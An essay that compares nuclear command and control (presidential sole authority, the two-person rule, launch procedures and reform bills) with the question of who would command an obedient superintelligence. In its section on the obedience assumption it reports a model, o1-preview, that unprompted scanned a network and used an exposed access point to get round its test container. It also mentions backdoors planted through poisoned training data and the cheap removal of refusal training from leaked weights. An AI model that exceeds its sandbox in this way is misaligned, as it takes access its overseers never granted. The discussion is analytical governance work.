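# Nuclear command and control as a precedent for commanding superintelligence

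## What nuclear command and control is, and why it is compared with commanding a superintelligence

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, rules and equipment through which a state decides whether to use its nuclear weapons, communicates the decision to its forces, and keeps anyone else from using the weapons. The official American definition, which appears in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, is narrower and covers only the president's authority over nuclear operations, exercised through a fixed chain of command. The radars, satellites, aircraft and radio links that deliver warnings and transmit orders are called nuclear command, control and communications. The Pentagon's public guide to the arsenal, the *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020), lists five jobs for this system: detecting and assessing an attack, planning,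 convening the decision-makers, receiving the president's orders, and directing the forces.

Writers on artificial intelligence have turned to this history because their field may produce superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If such a system carried out orders, its commander (the person or body whose orders it follows) would control something that might matter as much as a nuclear arsenal, and somebody would have to decide who that commander is. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in the *IV. The Project* section of *Situational Awareness* that he wants government to supply a sane chain of command, because "you can't have random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards) with the nuclear button".

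### Four questions

States with nuclear weapons have had to answer four questions: who may decide to use them, who must carry the order out, what physically prevents use without an order, and what happens if the commander is lost.

Release authority, the right to order the use of nuclear weapons, appears to rest with a single head of state in nearly every nuclear-armed country, as the historian Alex Wellerstein notes in the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making Individual Versus Group Process*. The American president needs nobody's consent to give the order, a policy known as sole authority. Kos's *A Sobering Duty* traces that policy from president to president.

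American military leaders may give advice if the president asks, but according to the Congressional Research Service, they must transmit and implement the order once the president has decided. The order goes out as an emergency action message, a short encrypted message to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter on keeping the weapons safe and under control, describes layers of obstacles that keep those crews from acting on their own. Crews need a code from outside. Many weapons have a permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. A two-person rule keeps anyone from being alone with a weapon. Deeper inside the weapon, a switch called a stronglink blocks electrical energy from the firing circuit until it receives one particular pattern of long and short pulses. A person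 has to enter this pattern, which stands for human intent, because the weapon does not store it.

The commander may also be dead or out of reach. The United States prepares for this partly with spare equipment, such as a flying command post that stands ready to take off within minutes, and partly with legal arrangements. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, compare three ways of replacing a lost president's decision. Constitutional succession runs through the vice president, the leaders of Congress and the cabinet, and may be too slow. Command could instead pass down the military hierarchy, but this is legally doubtful and could leave several people acting as president if communications fail and are later restored. The third option is predelegation, in which the president gives subordinates permission in advance, under stated conditions.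 Feaver and Geers prefer it because it avoids the delays of succession and is legally sounder than a handover to the military. But an officer with that permission must have everything a legitimate launch order requires, so the locks cannot stop that officer from giving an illegitimate one.

### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave this kind of conflict its usual name, the always/never dilemma. Political leaders want the weapons always to be available, even in the worst conditions, such as after a surprise attack, and never to be used by accident or without proper authority. The "always" requirement comes from deterrence. On the usual view, which War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* sets out, a threat to retaliate is credible only if retaliation is certain in all circumstances.

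The "never" demand fails if someone uses a nuclear weapon without a valid order, and the "always" demand fails if the force does nothing after a valid order has gone out.

The Department of Defense requires that a weapon's chance of premature nuclear detonation be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million for each credible accident. The United States had about 3,800 weapons in 2017, so the lifetime limit allows a total chance of roughly four in a million across the stockpile. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the risk that an officer with legitimate access will decide to misuse it.

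The two demands conflict, for example, when a missile battery in the field loses its link to the capital. If the crew needs a code from the capital, it cannot fire even when a valid order has been given. If the crew already holds the code, it can still fire, but it could also have fired without an order before the link failed. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, describes the first battery as failing safe and the second as failing deadly. Narang argues more broadly that every nuclear state has to hand over the ability to fire at some point, since otherwise nobody could fire, and that states differ mainly in when they do it. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use the weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side formally crosses a red line.

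The severity of the dilemma depends partly on how fast a response "always" requires. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, thinks an American response to a surprise nuclear attack could reasonably wait many hours, long enough to re-establish presidential control and to deliberate. If so, the United States still accepts some risk on the "never" side for the sake of speed it does not need. Feaver and Geers note that leaders have also demanded far tighter civilian control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones, and that some measures that secure this control make "always" and "never" harder to reconcile.

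The dilemma leaves out the most worrying failure for a machine that does as it is told, which is carrying out a valid order that is deranged or badly mistaken. A force that does this has satisfied "always" without breaking "never". Davis argues that a decision should be legitimate, rational and well informed as well as authorised, but finds that most of the engineering has gone into implementing whatever the president decides. Davis quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, on a launch system that "is designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision".

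### The right to decide, custody, and the ability to act

The authority to order a launch, custody of the weapon and the ability to set it off are separate. The Department of Defense defines custody as responsibility for controlling the transfer and movement of a weapon and access to it. The president does not hold the weapons but can direct civilian agencies to deliver them into military custody, under a federal statute cited in Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020). An American missile crew has custody but cannot launch because it lacks the code. A British submarine crew has no right to decide on a launch, but Narang notes that it has on board all the information it needs to launch.

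The same three things can be separated for an AI system. The right to decide would belong to whoever the law or a company's charter entitles to give the system orders. Custody would mean possessing the computers it runs on and its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The ability to act would mean being able, in practice, to make the system do something.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of what a government-backed effort to build superintelligence would require, contains two warnings that show why the separation is useful. A former OpenAI researcher described a flaw that would have let any employee copy model weights off the company's servers undetected, which would have given the employee custody without the right to command. A former Mossad cyber operative feared that China or Russia might plant a backdoor in an American system by tampering with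 its training data. Either country might then be able to direct the system without having custody or the right to command. Custody of weights also comes closer to ability than custody of a locked warhead does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that anyone with access to the weights can cheaply undo common kinds of training that make a model refuse requests.

### The assumption of obedience

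An obedient superintelligence reliably carries out the instructions of whoever is entitled to command it, whether or not those instructions are wise. This definition does not specify what makes someone entitled. The comparison with nuclear command assumes that the superintelligence is obedient, and the open question is who commands it.

That is a large assumption. *America's Superintelligence Project* draws on conversations with 12 current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who rarely put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence below 10%; typical answers ran from 10% to 80%. Twelve private conversations are a poor basis for a probability, and the study itself holds that control can be solved well enough for such a project, but the wide range of answers reflects how unsettled the question is. One of the study's examples shows how a model can carry out an instruction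 in a way nobody approved, without anything like rebellion. OpenAI's o1-preview model had to recover a piece of text from a software container that would not start because of a bug. Unprompted, it scanned the network, found an access point that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new container that printed the text.

A warhead has no aims of its own, so the designers of nuclear command could concentrate on the people around it. Assuming that an AI system is equally compliant is still useful because it makes the two cases comparable and isolates the question of human authority. That question would become more pressing if the technical problem of making AI compliant were solved.

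For now, the people in a position to command a superintelligence mostly work for companies. Several American developers openly aim to build systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Patell and Guest judged in February 2026 that companies, rather than the government, seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to do so. The government is already a customer and has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI.

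### What AI scholars have taken from nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI. She searched scholarly databases and the open web by keyword for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. To be included, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation for AI, or only proposed applying existing law to particular AI applications.

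The 43 works fall into four groups by problem area. The first covers the early years of the atomic age, including the failed Baruch Plan to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The second deals with security between rival states. It includes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that states deter one another from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The third covers whether AI needs international agreements or a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The fourth and newest group draws lessons on domestic safety from the regulation of nuclear power.

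Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons object that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, that private firms build it, and that it changes fast. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison still has value. Nuclear history supplies a vocabulary for strategic problems, including terms precise enough to show where AI departs from the precedent. It can also show which successful nuclear policies would fail for AI, and it makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed handing the bomb to an international authority. This is persuasive, but designers can learn more from a failed precedent about what to avoid than about what to build. Some of the authors Hatz reviews also worry about drawing lessons from a history that happened only once. That problem is slightly smaller for command arrangements, because nine states have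 had to devise them, though they watched one another while doing it.

None of the four areas covers command authority. The closest is a passing mention of "Permissive Action Links for AI", in work by Jeffrey Ding on whether rival states can share safety technology, which is a different question from who should hold the codes. The search method may partly explain this gap. The nuclear keywords that Hatz gives as examples include "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA", but none refers to command and control, so the search could have missed a paper on launch authority. The review therefore cannot show that nobody has written on the subject, but its broad search for nuclear lessons, which included checking reference lists, found no body of work on who should give the orders. A separate literature examines AI that helps human commanders make decisions about weapons within nuclear command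 systems, but it hardly addresses who commands the AI.

Work outside the review addresses only parts of the question. *America's Superintelligence Project* recommends requiring sign-off on risky training runs from several leaders, each answerable for a different concern, such as strategy, security or control of the system. Patell and Guest come closer to the nuclear question, although their purpose is to reassure foreign rivals that the United States would not use powerful AI to destroy them. One measure they consider is giving Congress a stronger say before a first strike, but they warn that the wording of such a law could leave a loophole. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never became law, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. An attack with AI-derived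 weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day, so a president could argue that the duty to consult did not apply.

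## The American president's sole authority to order a launch

The American president's sole authority rests more on custom and written policy than on any statute. Lawyers usually trace it to the president's role as commander in chief. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, finds its practical origin in decisions Harry Truman made between 1945 and 1948. John F. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to make this decision and that "history had given him this power."

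### How Truman came to hold the decision

Truman had little to do with the order that sent the first bomb to Hiroshima. As vice president he had not known the bomb project existed. On 25 April 1945, thirteen days after taking office, he read a memo in which the project's director, General Leslie Groves, treated the use of the bomb as settled and Japan as the target. In July the army chief of staff, George Marshall, asked for a draft order. Groves wrote it, Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it unchanged, and it went to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces. Spaatz was to drop the first bomb on one of four cities as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and further bombs as they became ready. The order cited the approval of Stimson and Marshall and did not mention Truman's. Truman learned of the bombing over lunch on the ship bringing him home from the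 Potsdam conference.

In his memoirs Truman insisted that the final decision had been his. Groves described Truman's part as "one of noninterference", and the documents Knight-Boyle assembles fit Groves's account better, although Truman could have stopped the bombing and did not. The July order was a standing instruction, meaning that it stayed in force and covered later acts without a new decision, so the crews needed no further order to bomb Nagasaki.

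On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves told Marshall that a third bomb would be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote back by hand that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." Japan had offered to surrender early that morning, and Truman told the cabinet that the war would go on but the atomic bombing would stop. The commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. Presidential control thus began with the cancellation of a standing instruction, after which each bomb needed its own decision.

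The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the bombs from the army to a commission of five civilians appointed by the president, and let the president order the commission to give weapons to the military. The Act did not require the president to approve each use once the military had the weapons, but this gap hardly mattered while civilians had custody.

When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, the defence secretary, James Forrestal, pressed for military custody of atomic bombs. Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use one. The bombs had no locks yet, so whoever held one could set it off, and keeping them away from the military was the only physical safeguard. On 16 September the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of a paper called NSC-30, which left the decision to use atomic weapons in war to the president and was the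 first formal statement of his sole authority.

Truman also refused to share the decision with allies. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain had promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. The 1946 Act ended that arrangement. Prime Minister Clement Attlee came to Washington in December 1950 to ask for a written commitment to consult, but Truman would state only a desire to keep him informed. Later presidents agreed to consult Britain and NATO, but with escape clauses such as "if time permits".

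### From preventing use to allowing fast use

Truman wanted to make nuclear use rarer, but today people usually defend sole authority on the grounds that one person can decide faster than several. Knight-Boyle dates the start of this change to the Korean War, when Truman's officials began to defend the president's freedom to act without allies, and the growth of Soviet forces completed it. In the late 1940s the American bomber command expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war. By 1957 it planned on two hours, and solid-fuelled missiles later cut the time to minutes. For a while presidents also relied on predelegation, but they gradually withdrew it.

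The two justifications cover different cases. The need for speed justifies having a single decision-maker when enemy missiles are in the air, but not when a president is considering a first strike, because the president can usually take a day to decide. Truman's argument does apply to a first strike, but it only justifies keeping the decision from generals, not excluding Congress or the cabinet. A government might likewise give one official sole command of a superintelligence to stop companies or generals from acting on their own, and later defend the arrangement because it is quick.

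### From warning to launch

Preparations for a launch begin years in advance. Each president issues written guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails, or keeps the existing guidance. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more detailed instructions, and planners at Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, match weapons to targets. Lawyers check the resulting options against the law of armed conflict. The planners keep revising the options, for example when Russia dismantles or builds a missile silo.

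If Russia launched its land-based missiles at the United States, they would arrive in about 30 minutes. Missiles from submarines near the coast might take half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service. American satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once and send the data to warning centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Teams there would tell their commanders how confident they were that the attack was real. Ground radars could detect the missiles about ten minutes after launch. Radars and infrared satellites work on different physical principles, so a fault is unlikely to affect both in the same way.

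The president could hear of the attack within minutes. Officers normally add progressively more senior people to an emergency conference call before the president joins, but in a massive surprise attack they would probably add the president immediately. The head of Strategic Command would describe the options, and the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could advise. Any of them might be out of reach, and the president could ignore them all. Once the president wants to discuss particular strikes, the officer in charge of the Pentagon's National Military Command Center opens a formal decision conference.

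A military aide accompanies the president everywhere with a briefcase, the "football", which holds the strike options and communications equipment. Jimmy Carter complained that the original war plans were too dense for a quick decision, so officials reduced them to a short list. One of Bill Clinton's military aides compared it to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can also ask for a strike that is not on the list. Planners could prepare one with a few weapons fairly quickly, with a shortened legal review, but a new plan for hundreds of weapons would take too long.

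To give the order, the president reads a code from an identity card called the "biscuit". The code confirms the president's identity but does not unlock the weapons. The command centre then turns the order into an emergency action message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Composing and sending it could take one minute. The crews would receive it within seconds and compare its codes with those on a sealed card from a safe. Land-based missiles, whose crews vote to launch by turning keys, could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives. Submarines would need about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

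Warning and these mechanical steps would leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. This common estimate assumes that the president wants to launch before the enemy's warheads land. Launching that early matters mainly for missiles in fixed silos, since submarines at sea and bombers already in the air would survive. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that current policy also lets the president absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, though with catastrophic losses. A president who gave up the option of firing the silo missiles could therefore take longer to decide.

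The president may also have to use uncertain information to decide in those few minutes. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning can be very high but almost never absolute. The United States received several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War. Ronald Reagan later asked how anyone could apply reason with six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

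### When the president wakes the military

The political scientist Peter Feaver told a Senate committee in 2017 that it matters whether the military is waking the president or the president is waking the military. The system exists for the first case, in which the military calls to report an incoming attack. But no American law limits the president to retaliation, and a president who called the command centre to order a strike when no attack was incoming would start the same mechanical steps.

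On that quiet day, no incoming missile would force a quick decision, so the officer who took the call could ask why the president wanted a strike and bring senior officials into a conference. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the right response would be to ask for more information rather than to say "no". Kehler and Weaver both think it extremely unlikely that a president could start a nuclear war on a whim. They know the procedures at first hand, but they are predicting how officers would behave in a situation that has never arisen. Kehler conceded that officers might in theory comply.

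Weaver worries more about an erratic president during a war, when there is already a reason to discuss nuclear weapons and it is easier to argue that a strike would be legal.

### What the law asks of the president and the officers

The president has no legal duty to consult anyone before ordering a launch. Stated US policy reserves nuclear weapons for extreme situations in which vital interests of the country, its allies or its partners are at stake, but a president could depart from this policy without breaking the law.

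A nuclear order must still comply with the law of armed conflict. The strike must serve a military need and be aimed at military targets rather than civilians, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. This last requirement leaves a wartime president a great deal of discretion. In Weaver's example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it saved 170 million American ones, provided that the president's side could show a lawyer that it would have that effect.

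American military law requires officers to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Disobeying a lawful order can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and the death penalty in wartime, so an officer who refuses an order risks severe punishment if it is later judged lawful. Kehler has written that members of the military must follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead more often to consultation and a modified order than to a refusal.

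The launch order that missile crews receive contains a plan, a time and some codes, but no reasons. Crews in an underground bunker cannot tell whether enemy missiles are on the way or the president is striking first, and they are entitled to presume that an order is legal if it reaches them through the proper channels. Engineers who run a superintelligence's computers could similarly be able to confirm that an instruction is genuine but not that it is lawful.

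A handful of senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command therefore have to judge whether a launch order is legal. They can ask lawyers but are not lawyers themselves, and courts could rule only after the strike. Lawyers review the prepared options in advance, but they cannot review the circumstances in which the president would use one. Senior officials have sometimes asked officers to check with them before acting on a launch order. James Schlesinger reportedly did so in 1974, and Mark Milley did around the end of Donald Trump's first term, but neither had the legal power to block an order.

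### Proposals for reform

In a 2023 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Some reformers fear that a president who knows the facts could order a strike nobody else would approve, so they want to require somebody else's agreement. Others fear that a president could act on a false alarm, so they want to allow more time for the decision.

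Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in 2017, and again in January 2025, that would give Congress the decision on first use. Under the 2017 text, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* examines, a president could not strike first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised a nuclear first strike in the declaration. Markey and Lieu argue that a nuclear first strike is obviously an act of war, so it should need Congress's approval. Knight-Boyle replies that the line between first use and retaliation is less clear than it looks, that presidents often use force without asking Congress, and that restricting a commander in chief in the middle of a war may be unconstitutional. Allies may also object. Dumbacher notes that countries under American nuclear protection want the United States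 to stay willing to use nuclear weapons against an enemy that inflicts extreme damage, even if that enemy has not used nuclear weapons.

Supporters can answer the constitutional objection by pointing out that Congress has legislated about nuclear weapons before. It took the bombs away from the army in 1946, and after accidents in Spain and Greenland it restricted training with live weapons. But those laws dealt with custody and handling, and a limit on use in war goes further. Under the 2017 bill, a strike counts as first use only if the president has not determined that the enemy launched a nuclear attack first. The president makes that determination alone, so the bill would do little to stop a president who was mistaken about an attack or lied about one.

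Elissa Slotkin proposed a milder rule in a U.S. House bill, *H.R. 8902* (2022). The defence secretary would have had to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war, but notification alone would not have let Congress stop the strike.

Other proposals would keep the decision in the executive branch but require other officials to certify the order. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested in 2017 that the defence secretary certify that an order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except under enemy attack. Rep. Scott Peters' *HR 3564 “Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025”* would require only the defence secretary to certify to congressional leaders that a first strike was valid and legal, with exceptions for defending the country or its allies against nuclear attack. Peters argues that Congress can act because the Constitution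 does not define the commander in chief's powers.

Certification is attractive mainly because it would give officers something definite to check. Betts and Waxman think that depending on military disobedience without clear legal backing is unreliable and bad for the constitution. If a certificate were missing, an officer could decline to proceed without settling a question of international law. Knight-Boyle objects that people would argue over whether an enemy attack was under way, that the delay could weaken deterrence, and that unelected officials would in effect hold a veto. Delay matters much less when nobody is attacking. The harder problem is that the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them.

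A broader proposal would require a second senior official to approve any launch, including retaliation. Knight-Boyle thinks such a veto would probably be unconstitutional and finds no good candidate for the role. If that official died, could not be reached, or disagreed with the president, the United States might be unable to answer an attack. Limiting the rule to first strikes would remove most of that danger, since the country could wait until the official was replaced. The vice president would be more independent than a cabinet secretary, because the president cannot dismiss the vice president, but the constitutional objection would remain.

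The remaining proposals leave the president with sole authority and try to allow more time for the decision. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, have long urged nuclear powers to give their leaders more time. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina, an arms control advocate, want to take land-based missiles off alert and end the option of launching on a warning. They argue, as Davis does, that the response does not have to be immediate.

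Weaver objects to standing down missiles for two reasons. The guidance systems of the Minuteman missiles were built to run continuously and often fail to restart, so nobody knows how many missiles would come back into service or how fast. And if Russia and the United States both stood down their missiles, each might race to restore them in a crisis, and whoever finished first might be tempted to strike. Weaver would rather reduce the pressure to launch quickly by sending more submarines to sea and putting bombers on alert when a crisis begins, so that losing the silos would matter less. Knight-Boyle points out that an adversary could read those steps as preparations for an attack. Better engineering might solve the restart problem, but the race would be harder to prevent.

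Under another idea, which Dumbacher calls "decide under attack", the president would choose a response while the missiles were in flight but order the military to carry it out later. Dumbacher expects that the military won't adopt it because of concerns about deterrence and reassuring allies. Feaver has suggested using missile defences to shoot down the incoming warheads and gain time. These defences would have to work against a large attack, and rivals could respond by building more missiles.

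Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons for as long as they exist. That seems too pessimistic about first strikes. Most of the practical objections to limiting that authority concern a country already under attack, and they are much weaker when the president starts the exchange. The constitutional question and the worries of allies still apply to first strikes. Dumbacher also thinks that limits on a first strike are more achievable than changes to retaliation, but observes that few members of Congress have signed on to the bills.

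### The debate during the Iran war

The question became more urgent after Trump went to war with Iran, alongside Israel, on 28 February 2026. Soon afterwards Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, examined what could stop Trump from using nuclear weapons there. In *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, Goldsmith (2026) starts from an interview in which Trump said that only his own morality and mind limited his global powers. Goldsmith fears that this is true of his power to use nuclear weapons.

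Goldsmith writes that most international lawyers would consider most or all nuclear strikes in the conflict illegal, but that the president's own lawyers would be unlikely to oppose them. As evidence, Goldsmith cites the administration's attacks on boats it linked to drug cartels. The Office of Legal Counsel approved the attacks after accepting without question Trump's doubtful finding that the country was in an armed conflict with the cartels. Officers might still refuse and risk a court martial, but the launch system is designed to avoid such resistance.

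This worry is harder to dismiss than the general one about a president who loses his mind, because it involves officials who follow normal procedure and approve the order. It also counts against the certification bills, which would rely on similar officials. But a nuclear attack is much graver than strikes on boats, and the lawyers who approved the strikes might refuse to approve a nuclear attack. Goldsmith did not think a new statute was achievable and asked Congress to question the White House closely about its war aims, including the most extreme possibilities.

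On 7 April Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight", according to a Senate resolution posted by Bill Sponsor. The threat did not mention nuclear weapons, but the Union of Concerned Scientists called for a law against first use, and two days later Rep. Gabe Vasquez endorsed the Peters bill in *Rep. Vasquez Backs Bill to Prevent President from Unilaterally Escalating Iran War* (2026). On 23 April, for the first time in the war, Trump explicitly ruled out using nuclear weapons in Iran, the Council for a Livable World reported. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) still argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Trump has many of the psychological characteristics that could lead a president to use the weapons unwisely.

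In June, after months of fighting, both houses of Congress voted to pull American forces out of the war, by 215 to 208 in the House and 50 to 48 in the Senate. *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026) notes that the resolution did not have the force of law and that the war went on. A similar vote would be even less use against a nuclear strike than against a conventional war, because the strike could be over before Congress met.

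The alarm returned in the autumn. In September Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, testified to senators that the department was increasing the president's nuclear options (Klippenstein, 2026, *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*). He said the purpose was to deter or respond to a nuclear contingency, and did not link it to Iran. In late October more than 200 organisations asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (Common Dreams, 2026). The broadcaster Tucker Carlson then claimed that a nuclear strike might be days away, but offered no evidence, according to *Trump threatens to give Iran "the hammer" as Carlson alleges nuclear plot* (Cole, 2026). Trump used "the hammer" to mean further strikes, and did not say they would be nuclear.

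Although Congress changed hands in the elections of 3 November, Eyal (2026) judged in *With US Congress flipped, Trump faces hard choices on the Iran war* that Trump had never been freer to bomb Iran. On 19 November Trump joined the leaders of Russia and China in reaffirming that a nuclear war must never be fought, but their statement, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), did not change who can order a launch. In December, 116 experts, academics and former officials urged Congress to cut off funding for the war, as reported in Common Dreams' *116 Experts, Academics and Former Officials Urge Congress* (2026).

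As of early December 2026, neither the Markey–Lieu bill nor the Peters bill had become law. Markey had also drafted an amendment to the fiscal 2026 defence bill that would limit first use (U.S. Senate, 2025). Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If the president vetoed a new version, two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override.

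## The two-person rule

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to act together before anyone can take a critical step with a nuclear weapon. American forces apply it when they handle weapons or codes and when they launch. It does not bind the president. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) describes it as a ban on access or control by any single person "other than the president".

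The rule therefore divides the work of carrying out an order but leaves the decision with one person. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), which compares the nine nuclear-armed states, explains that this division makes it more likely that the forces will use nuclear weapons only when the proper authority orders it.

Lewis and Tertrais also point out that "two-person rule" can refer to several arrangements. Two people may have to act physically, for example by turning keys at the same time or entering separate parts of a code. The law may instead require a second official to be present to verify what the first one does, and the two sometimes report to different superiors. Or a state may run two chains of command, one for the missiles and another for the warheads, so that neither can produce a usable weapon alone.

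### Handling weapons and codes

The Air Force designates the areas where people could reach a nuclear weapon or its critical parts as "no-lone zones". A U.S. Air Force (2020) instruction requires a team in such a zone to include at least two people who have passed a reliability screening, completed safety training and been assigned to the task. Each must also be able to notice promptly if the other does something wrong, so merely watching is not enough. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and a guard who controls the entrance cannot count as the partner of someone inside.

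A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they don't. Anyone who detects a violation must report it, and military personnel who ignore the rule can face prosecution. Teams may depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon's security.

The U.S. Air Force now claims less for the two-person rule than it did in 2013. In that year's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs*, the rule's purpose was to make sure that a lone individual "cannot" perform an incorrect act. Since 2020 the stated purpose has been to minimise and detect opportunities for such an act.

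Codes need similar treatment, because a person who collected enough of them would not need to touch a weapon to launch it. Older U.S. Air Force missile safety rules barred any individual or courier team from having access at one time to a combination of codes that revealed everything needed for a launch. The same method works for ordinary locks. When a maintenance team works in a launch centre whose critical parts have been removed, two padlocks can secure the entrance, and no one person may know both combinations.

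### Voting to launch a Minuteman missile

A squadron of Minuteman IIIs, the American land-based missiles, has 50 missiles and five underground launch centres. Two officers staff each centre and cast one "vote" to launch by turning their keys together at the set time. The switches were 12 feet apart in Delta One, an old launch centre that the National Park Service describes, so one person could not turn both keys.

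Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an article for the Air Force, that launching the missiles normally requires votes from two separate crews, which prevents a single launch centre from "going rogue". The second vote can also come from an airborne command post.

The vote gives individual officers little power to stop a launch. Knight-Boyle notes that because two of the five crews are enough, six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still fly. That holds if the six make up three whole crews. Four officers in different crews could block the vote, since every crew needs both its members and only one complete crew would remain. But officers in separate bunkers would have to refuse independently or coordinate within minutes, and even then the missiles can be set to accept commands from an aircraft. Wiese presents this as a strength, because several launch centres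 can override one that tries to block an authorised launch, and the aircraft could launch the missiles even if every crew below ground had been compromised.

The requirement for two votes also has exceptions. Bruce Blair, who had served on a missile crew, described them in a letter published by Arms Control Wonk as *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (2008). A single crew's vote can launch up to all 50 missiles if its centre is the only one to survive an attack, or if the other crews do nothing to inhibit the launch. The exceptions serve the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, since otherwise an enemy could disable 50 missiles by destroying four launch centres. In peacetime, however, they make protection against a rogue crew depend on other crews being awake. Blair wrote that crew members were allowed to nap in turn, that the officer on watch sometimes fell asleep too, and that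 napping technically broke the two-person rule. Practice may have changed since 2008.

### Launching from a submarine

A submarine cannot rely on crews elsewhere to outvote its own, so its launch procedure requires several people on board to cooperate. At least two people first check the order. The captain and the executive officer, the second in command, then open a double safe to which each has a different combination. According to Lewis and Tertrais, the safe contains the card for authenticating the order and the "fire control" key. The captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer all take part in the launch itself.

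Until about 1997, American submarines had no device that prevented a launch without a coded order from outside. The division of tasks among the crew therefore mattered more at sea than in the missile fields. It also gave each participant more power to interrupt a launch, because no other submarine could fire that boat's missiles.

### The arithmetic of approval

These arrangements use k-of-n approval, in which an action goes ahead if at least k of n people or groups agree. The Minuteman vote is normally 2-of-5, with each two-officer crew counting as one voter. A simple calculation shows what the designers gain by requiring two votes and by having five crews able to cast them.

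Suppose that each voter wrongly votes to launch, without a valid order, with probability p, and fails to act on a valid order with probability q. Suppose also that the voters' errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake makes nobody else's more or less likely. The two ways the system can fail then have these probabilities:

- Wrongful launch = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ
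- Failure to launch on a valid order = the sum, for i from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, i) × (1 − q)ⁱ × qⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i voters out of n. The first sum covers every case in which at least k voters wrongly decide to launch. The second covers every case in which fewer than k voters act on a valid order.

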